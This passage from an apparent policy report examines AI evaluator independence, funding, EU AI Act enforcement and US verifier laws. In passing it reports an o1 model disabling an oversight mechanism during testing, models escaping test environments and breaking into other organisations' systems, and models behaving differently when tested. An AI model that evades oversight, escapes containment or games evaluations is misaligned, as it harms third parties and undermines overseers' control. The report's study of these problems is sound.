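| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half of auditors, and 35,000 or 40,000 for the others |

Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. The ordinary price was lower, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

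The researchers also had the colleges take readings at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, to compare the two systems. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, only 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the colleges'. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

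The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore probably came from the same auditors responding to different incentives, rather than from recruiting more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system polluted less than plants in the ordinary system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

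Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately.

### What AI evaluation can borrow

Random rechecks may work even better for AI than for factories. Pollution changes from day to day, but a second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the tests on the same checkpoint with the same harness. The developer would have to keep that checkpoint and let the second evaluator use it. Paying evaluators from a central pool also carries over to AI, as long as the rate covers careful work.

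Random assignment is harder to apply to AI evaluation. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and all of them took standard readings. Few organisations can test a leading model for deception, and their methods differ. A random draw could also send biologists to assess a cybersecurity risk. An independent body could instead choose among the evaluators qualified for each subject.

Paying AI evaluators for accuracy could even do harm. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants by the same procedures, so a large gap between their results usually meant that the auditor was wrong. An AI evaluator that finds a rare failure another evaluator missed may have done the better job. A bonus for agreement would discourage evaluators from looking hard for such failures.

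The Gujarat regulator also had legal powers that most AI evaluators lack. It received the audit reports directly and could disconnect a plant's electricity. Even so, roughly 30% of the plants in the trial submitted no audit in a given year. A developer that dislikes the terms of a voluntary evaluation can decline it, and may be free to ignore a truthful report.

### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. It offers to pay all its assessors, in money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. This policy rules out making payment conditional on what the assessor writes, as plants in Gujarat could do with their auditors. Assessors can still hope for repeat work, however, because OpenAI decides whom to invite next time.

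The confidentiality terms cover OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. One excerpt lifts the restriction on most information after two years, except for trade secrets. Another treats the outputs of unreleased models and model versions as confidential, so an evaluator that tested an early checkpoint might need permission to publish those results even after the final model was released.

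Evaluators may use their work in non-commercial research and publications, but only with OpenAI's "approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that non-disclosure agreements allow it to share information that evaluators need. Some kind of review is reasonable, because a report could accidentally reveal a trade secret or misdescribe the model's settings, and the developer is well placed to notice. OpenAI also lists reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that were published after its review. One is Apollo's report on o1, the model that disabled an oversight mechanism during testing, so the company does not block everything unflattering. But the list doesn't show how many other reports OpenAI refused, delayed or changed.

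Critics object to OpenAI having the power to refuse approval, however it has used that power so far. The published clause does not limit the grounds for refusal, while the company's explanation mentions only confidentiality and accuracy. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control. Companies could redact certain kinds of sensitive information, but only for a limited time. OpenAI's later terms for Apollo's embedded assessment move in this direction by protecting unfavourable findings.

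### The Forum's five conditions

The Forum is a network of organisations that test AI or study how to test it. Transluce founded and chairs it. The open letter appeared on 18 September 2026, shortly after company leaders had promised to host embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and Transluce's *Governance* page now gives the number as over 200. The letter sets out five minimum conditions:

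1. Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on what they find.
2. Companies should host several evaluators with different views and expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
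4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues if they upset a company.
5. Evaluators should have access equal to that of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter does not forbid ordinary fees from a developer. Continued funding would reduce the pressure on evaluators to please a company, but the letter doesn't specify who should provide it. Several signatories run organisations that do this kind of work, so they stand to gain from more of it. The conditions would also bind them, however.

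The letter gives AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the Forum published in December 2025, as an example of such terms. METR and Transluce have both used it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes several of its requirements. The company whose system is being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of that company holds in the evaluator. The checklist also covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

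Bak-Coleman argues that this leaves large gaps. The employment question misses people who have just left a company, recently finished consulting for it or are discussing a job there. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so readers could find out, but not from the checklist. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

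AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would at least require Goodfire to disclose it.

The general duty to disclose conflicts could cover many of these cases, but it relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts. Specific questions with dates would leave less to their judgement. Bak-Coleman also raises the problem of an evaluator's hope of future access, which no checklist can do much about.

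### Are evaluators too close to one movement?

Critics also question evaluators' beliefs and social ties. Many of the complaints concern effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risks. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too closely tied to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to the movement. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is the spouse of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Another person had recently left Anthropic for METR.

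METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well qualified to judge what models can do. This is a reasonable defence of hiring them, but not of having them work on assessments of recent employers.

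*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the whole structure, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Under METR's own policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole network and asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected those companies. Bak-Coleman expects some to answer that donors have given away their shares or that former employees have sold theirs, but argues that public trust depends on how the arrangement looks as well as on what individuals do.

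The criticisms imply different errors. Someone with a financial stake in a company or friends there may be too lenient with it, while someone convinced that AI threatens humanity may be too quick to see danger in an ambiguous transcript. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. Shared beliefs could also lead evaluators to put more effort into studying some risks, such as loss of control, than others, such as discrimination.

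Bak-Coleman's map of connections shows why people might distrust evaluators, but it doesn't show that any finding was wrong. In Gujarat, the researchers could measure bias because the colleges repeated the auditors' readings. A similar check here would be to give the same transcripts to an evaluator with different sympathies and see whether the conclusions held. The critics also have interests. According to Curi, the White House favours letting the industry police itself, and the executives run companies that evaluators might criticise.

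### Four sources of funding

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | They profit from the models, so the public doesn't bear the cost | Evaluators depend on the companies they judge |
| Government | Evaluators don't need the developer's money, and may gain legal powers | Priorities and budgets change with politics |
| Philanthropy | Evaluators can refuse company money and study neglected risks | A few donors with similar views, or with AI investments, can shape the field |
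| Insurers | They lose money when a bad model causes an insured loss | They may ignore harms that no policy covers |

Credit ratings offer some evidence about what happens when a company pays for its own assessment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies appeared to have more business at stake.

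Government funding removes that dependence, but officials still need the expertise. Scale AI argues that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities, and presents private testers as the alternative. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Philanthropy can pay skilled people to work independently, but it can't make developers give them access. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risks, notes that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access.

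Insurers have a more direct reason to want accurate results, since missing a dangerous model could cost them money and a false alarm could lose them a customer. This incentive works best for harms that are common enough to price, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong refund terms. An insurer has less reason to investigate a catastrophe that its policies exclude or that would bankrupt it anyway. It might also keep its test results private to stay ahead of other insurers. Insurance wouldn't necessarily bring in new people either, since Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is also a board member and former chief operating officer of the evaluator METR.

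A central pool could combine several of these sources. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If developers had to pay into the clearinghouse and could not choose who tested them, it would share two important features with the Gujarat reform. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends creating trusted institutions before a disaster forces governments to act, and cites the success of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began by inspecting steam boilers.

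Whoever runs such a pool would gain much of the power developers now have, including the power to stop hiring an evaluator that causes trouble. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder and that companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards. A pool that became evaluators' only funder would violate the first recommendation, so evaluators would still need some income from elsewhere.

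## What must a test establish before a regulator can act on it?

A regulator can act on a test result only if the result is relevant to a power the law gives the regulator. A product team has more freedom. If a new model seems slightly worse at answering customers, the team can offer it to 1% of them for a week, count the complaints and switch back. Nobody outside the company can demand reasons, and a wrong decision lasts only a week. A regulator that takes a model off the market affects every user at once and may have to defend the decision in court, so it needs stronger evidence. The test must also treat competing companies alike, withstand a challenge, remain reliable after companies have studied the rule, and produce results in time to prevent harm.

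### From a score to a breach of the law

Suppose a law forbids selling any dosing model that makes serious errors in more than 1% of cases, and defines a serious error as a dose at least ten times too high or too low. The 86% score from the dose test doesn't show whether the model breaks this law, because the scoring rule treated all wrong answers alike. The regulator rereads the 28 wrong answers and finds three serious errors, a rate of 1.5%.

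Three serious errors in 200 questions is a rate above the legal limit, but it is weak evidence of a breach. The 95% range for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, and a model exactly at the limit would make three or more serious errors in about a third of such tests. If the regulator found 30 serious errors in 2,000 questions, the rate would be the same, but the range would narrow to about 1.0% to 2.1%. The lower end of that range is just above the limit, so the regulator would have a case.

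The legislature decides whether the regulator must prove a breach or the company must prove compliance, and that choice can matter more than the quality of the test. In the smaller test, three errors in 200 are too few to prove a breach, so the model stays on sale if the burden of proof is on the regulator, but the same result keeps it off the market if the burden is on the company.

Treating companies alike takes more than giving them all the same questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way. It is more flexible about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look incapable. So a regulator testing for a dangerous capability might fix the scoring and the budget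 but let the harness vary. It couldn't let companies choose the harness, though, because a company that wants a low score could propose a poor harness.

A company also needs a fair chance to dispute the result. The regulator therefore has to keep the exact version of the model, the questions, the transcripts and the scoring rule so that someone else can repeat the test. A team comparing two checkpoints does not need to keep most of these records.

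### When a company knows the procedure

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a company can defeat a test when it knows the procedure. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, running each car through a fixed sequence of speeds. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by measuring what the cars emitted while driving on ordinary roads.

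The laboratory instruments worked properly, but the error came in generalizing from the laboratory to the road, which Kane would call extrapolation. An AI developer can cause the same failure without cheating, by training a model on the kinds of questions the developer expects the regulator to ask. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse, since a model may behave differently under test even if nobody at the company wants it to.

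Measuring cars in ordinary use exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and a regulator could likewise run unannounced tests on the product the public uses. It could also keep its questions secret, but secrecy conflicts with the company's right to challenge the result, because the company can't dispute an answer key it hasn't seen. One compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions in advance and, after the test, show the company the questions its model failed. The regulator would then have to retire those questions and pay for new ones.

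*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) compares four common methods: benchmarks, red-team tests, impact assessments and audits. Evaluators usually run benchmarks and red-team tests before deployment, and these cover only a short period. Audits cover more, but they usually come after deployment. None of the four can show a system's effect, because that requires a comparison with similar people or places that don't use it. A regulator that waits for such a comparison may get better evidence too late, while one that acts before release has to rely on tests that measure the harm less directly.

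### The European Union's evaluation duty

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

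The Act sets no pass mark. To show a breach, the Commission (the EU's executive) has to establish that the provider failed in its duties, for example by testing the model badly or failing to address a known risk. It doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. This suits a field with no agreed threshold, but it makes the quality of an evaluation a legal question.

Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily and use to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, an appendix to the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate three things:

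- Internal validity means that the result is sound within the test itself, and doesn't come from a software fault or leaked answers.
- External validity means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that someone else with the same materials could get the same result.

Volkswagen's laboratory results would have done well on the first and third of these and failed the second.

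The Code also asks signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Both exceptions are understandable, but together they could let many models avoid outside evaluation. Few organisations can do this work, so a search may well fail. The exception for similar models has the same weakness as Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Fable 5, since an error in the first assessment carries over to the second.

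### What the Commission can do, and what it needs first

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Act generally requires stronger grounds for stronger measures.

| Power | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|
| Require information from the provider | A stated legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluate the model itself or through independent experts | Too little information to judge whether the provider complies, or a systemic risk to investigate |
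| Require the provider to reduce a risk | A serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, arising from the Commission's own evaluation |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Grounds for thinking the step necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, which can include withholding information or refusing access |

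The penalty in the last row matters for the quality of the evidence: a provider that can be fined for refusing access can't safely protect itself by giving the regulator nothing to examine.

An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how this works. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions by which a provider must give access to its model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation also covers the selection of independent experts, the protection of confidential information, and time limits. A provider facing a fine can submit written observations on the Commission's preliminary findings and has rights of access to the file. An evaluation that may lead to a fine therefore needs records detailed enough to withstand a challenge from the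 provider.

The Commission may struggle to do much of this testing itself. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the 140 people in the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, were working on AI safety. That count dates from before August, when the office was still waiting for its full powers. If the number is still similar, independent experts will probably have to do much of the technical work.

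### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious use of these powers concerns the models that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. At the end of August, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had sent information requests to providers of the most advanced models. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reports more than 30 recipients, but the Commission did not publish a list.

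In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found the documents insufficient. Virkkunen said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records a special meeting of its outside experts on 9 October to discuss such losses of control.

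As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The commentary on Huxiu argues that the main duties therefore begin only when a provider puts a model on the market, so they don't cover dangerous models still in testing. It attributes this gap to legislators having a finished, unchanging product in mind.

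*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act reaches further and may cover models that a company uses only internally. This matters for OpenAI because an internal-only research model had the largest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act, but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

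It is unclear whether the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market covers tests in which a model breaks into another company's servers. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", and such a break-in happens in the real world. But the Act defines that kind of testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these break-ins. The answer may also depend on the model, because the exemption doesn't apply if the model was already on the market when the company tested it.

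Further tests of the models cannot resolve this dispute, because the Commission already knows that they escaped. To establish a breach, it needs records of what each company knew about the risk and what it did to contain the models, and a reading of the law that a court will accept. The question is likely to come up again. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had reached the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

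### American testing and state laws

In the United States, federal testing of AI models before release has depended on companies' cooperation. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to competitiveness and national security. According to Ho and colleagues, CAISI remained active into 2026 but had narrowed its focus to foreign models and to risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its results can inform a company or another agency, but a voluntary agreement gives it no power to stop a release. Its work also rests on executive decisions, so it can change with each administration.

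Several states have gone further, mostly by trying to create a profession of independent verifiers. These are outside organisations, usually licensed or otherwise officially approved, that check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws and proposals as of October 2026.

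| Measure | Status | What it does | Must developers undergo evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets a state agency recognise qualified verifiers | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires independent audits for catastrophic risk | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
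| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Commissions a study of whether verifiers would be useful | No |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary, revocable licence | No |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would have CAISI license verifiers to assess frontier models | Yes, twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Would have the Commerce Department license verifiers | Yes, very large frontier developers, twice a year |

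Of the laws enacted so far, only the one in Illinois requires developers to undergo an outside audit. California will recognise verifiers, but developers don't have to hire them. Connecticut lets a company that passes use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This could persuade companies to take part, but it also gives them a reason to want an easy test.

The federal discussion draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would help with one of the AI Evaluator Forum's concerns, that companies might sue evaluators over unflattering findings. But it would also protect a verifier that carelessly passed a dangerous model.

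### What a licensed verifier's finding should cover

Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to one version of a system, for stated uses and users, and to list whatever the verifier left out. A finding about one hospital's dosing tool wouldn't apply to another hospital with different procedures, or to the next version of the model. The verifier would record its plan before testing began and explain any later changes.

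Under their proposal, a company could correct a fault or dispute the finding, and the verifier would then retest the system and check that the correction hadn't damaged anything else. A separate panel would consider technical disputes, and the record would show any that remained unresolved. If a company withheld information, the verifier could report insufficient evidence as a valid outcome. This removes one reason to withhold information, because doing so would no longer lead to a clean report.

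Kalkar and colleagues object that most current proposals concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. The same model might screen job applicants at one company and draft emails at another, and perhaps only the first use needs a verifier. Some of the group work for organisations with a professional interest in broader evaluation, but their point is sound. A regulator of employment or medicine needs evidence about a particular use, which a test for catastrophic risk won't supply.

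A licence can show that a verifier is competent and independent, but even a well-designed licensing scheme can't supply a valid test where none exists. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to are still very difficult to build.

### The validity case

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose a document called a validity case. In it, an institution that wants to act on an AI system's output would have to state the claim behind the decision, the supporting evidence and assumptions, and the people and setting the claim applies to. It would also have to name who would respond to challenges and which changes would require a new assessment.

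Mukundan and colleagues' main example is an employer who wants to reject job applicants automatically, using a model that predicts whether a person will stay for a year. The model has predicted well for past employees, and managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The researchers separate three claims. The first is that the model can predict whether applicants will stay for a year. Its record covers only people the company chose to hire, so it doesn't establish that the model works for everyone who applies. The second is that leaving early shows a lack of diligence, but people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. The third is that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment, which even perfect predictions wouldn't prove.

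An assessor could reach one of four findings, each with its own consequence:

1. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
2. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, the institution must find more, narrow the use or hold off.
3. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may rely on the system for that use only, with monitoring.
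4. If the evidence contradicts the claim or a key assumption fails, the institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

The employer would have to drop the claim about diligence and hold off on automatic rejection. The dose model might get the third finding, with permission to propose doses for a pharmacist to check but not to set doses on its own.

This is close to Kane's method, but adds a stated consequence for a gap in the argument. Some of the groundwork already exists. The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a separate category that includes many hiring tools, to examine their assumptions about what their data measure, and NIST's voluntary guidance distinguishes several kinds of validity. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that validity cases improve decisions, and that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.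 They designed the scheme for decisions about individuals. A developer could use the same structure to argue that a model won't help a novice build a weapon, but the evidence would be much harder to collect.

### Evaluation that continues after release

The case for a test's validity can go out of date as soon as the model or its users change. Ho and colleagues therefore argue for evaluation throughout a system's life, based on law rather than goodwill. They think much of the legal basis already exists. A 1993 law requires US federal agencies to set goals and measure their performance, and other laws tie government purchases to testing. Federal guidance also tells agencies to test high-impact AI systems in realistic conditions before use and to monitor them afterwards.

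They would add pilot projects, randomised trials and continuing quality checks to these duties. For example, a benchmark might show that a model identifies diseases accurately, but finding out whether patients receive fewer wrong diagnoses would require comparing similar clinics with and without the model.

A NIST pilot study shows why one kind of evidence may not be enough. It combined the impressions of testers who tried seven AI applications with the judgements of trained annotators who reviewed the results. For one application, the testers rated the risk of invalid output at 5.00 out of 10, while the annotators rated it at 3.58. For another, the testers rated it at 2.24 and the annotators at 3.52. The testers therefore rated the first application as much riskier than the second, while the annotators rated the two almost the same.

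Ho and colleagues also warn that legal duties to measure performance can fail. Under the 1993 law, some agencies learned to set targets they were sure to meet. In its recent plan, the Social Security Administration set a target of processing initial disability claims within 215 days and promoted automation as a way to meet it, but said little about how it would measure the accuracy of the automated steps. Goodhart's law can therefore affect the government's own tests as well as those it imposes on companies.

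This argument is strongest for systems that an agency or hospital uses every day, where errors happen often enough to measure and the organisation can change what it does in response. It is less useful for rare disasters, because nobody can run a randomised trial of a biological attack.

### Would these demands delay action?

Critics worry that if regulators had to validate a test before doing anything, a developer could carry on for as long as evaluators argued about methods. The forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. It cites experts' wide disagreement about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and about how to make it safe, as a reason for caution.

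The objection is strong against some proposals. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A test can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but it can hardly show that someone is about to use it, so even a sound test might never meet that standard.

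A test can be valid without providing certainty. If a regulator claims only that it can't yet rule out a serious danger, weak evidence may fully support that claim. When missing a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, even a small probability of danger can justify a temporary restriction. But the regulator shouldn't present the same weak evidence as proof that the model is dangerous, or use it to justify a large fine.

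Whether a regulator can act also depends on who has the burden of proof. If a company had to show that its model was safe, three serious errors in 200 answers would leave the company waiting for better evidence. But a long hold could keep a useful model from patients, and an official could use a low standard of proof against a company the government dislikes. A time limit on temporary restrictions would reduce both risks, as long as the regulator used the time to run a better test.

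### Do published findings lead to action?

Many findings seem to lead to nothing that the public can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims, and that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. In November 2026, the Belfer Center study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examined what happens after outsiders find a problem. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

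The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings in these reports. They selected 211 that were adverse, came from tests of an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They then searched for a specific and proportionate public response from the company to each of the 179. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86.0%.

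Companies may have considered or fixed some of the 86% of findings that drew no public response. Suppose an outside team finds a prompt that makes a model recommend tenfold overdoses. The company retrains the model, the fault disappears, and the release notes mention only "better medical answers". The study would count this as a missing response because the company didn't credit the finding. A company might also keep a security fix quiet to avoid helping attackers, reply to the evaluators privately, or have good reasons to think that the finding was wrong. The true response rate could be anywhere from 14%, if companies dealt with none of the 154 findings without a public response, to 100%, if they quietly dealt with all of them. The public record can't narrow that range. A public response also doesn't prove that the problem is gone, since a new safeguard may not work.

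The study also looked for effects on policy and found documented uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings. Only one case involved binding action. The evidence may often have been too weak or too far removed from any legal test, but regulators also had few powers for most of the period. The Commission's powers under the AI Act, for example, began in the study's final month.

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, correcting the problem and checking the correction. A company could send sensitive details only to the regulator. If the law required companies to reply to every serious finding within a fixed time, the regulator could at least treat a missing reply as a breach and act on it.

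## How can a customer tell whether a model will work for them?

A customer can act on a bad test result without any legal power, because it can decline to buy. Finding a relevant result is harder. A hospital, law firm or city council wants to know whether a particular system will do a particular job well enough to be worth the cost when used with the organization's own data, staff and procedures. Published scores rarely cover those local details, which is partly why the product teams that Hardy and colleagues interviewed wanted more than a ranking of models.

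Customers usually buy a product, and the model is only one part of it. The model from the dose test might reach a hospital inside software that looks up the patient's weight, writes the prompt and shows the answer to a pharmacist. If the software looks up an old weight, even a perfect model will propose the wrong dose. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, found that the same model, GPT-5, did better when a prompt told it to check its own documents. Its win rate rose by five percentage points, and the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

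Customers also need to distinguish outputs from outcomes, which are much more expensive to test. The dose the product proposes is an output, and whether patients receive fewer wrong doses is an outcome. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) classifies evaluation methods in a similar way. Benchmarks measure a system's immediate output, such as how often it gives the right answer, while programme evaluation measures whether an AI assistant improves the quality of people's work.

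### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a fairly simple statistical one, not a language model, but the hospitals, like today's AI buyers, had to decide how far to trust the vendor's figures.

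Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. An AUC of 0.80 means that the model ranks the patient with the condition higher in 80 out of 100 such pairs, not that it diagnoses 80% of patients correctly.

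*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 patients (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the flagged patients, about 12%, had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Of those 843, only 183 had not already received antibiotics on time.

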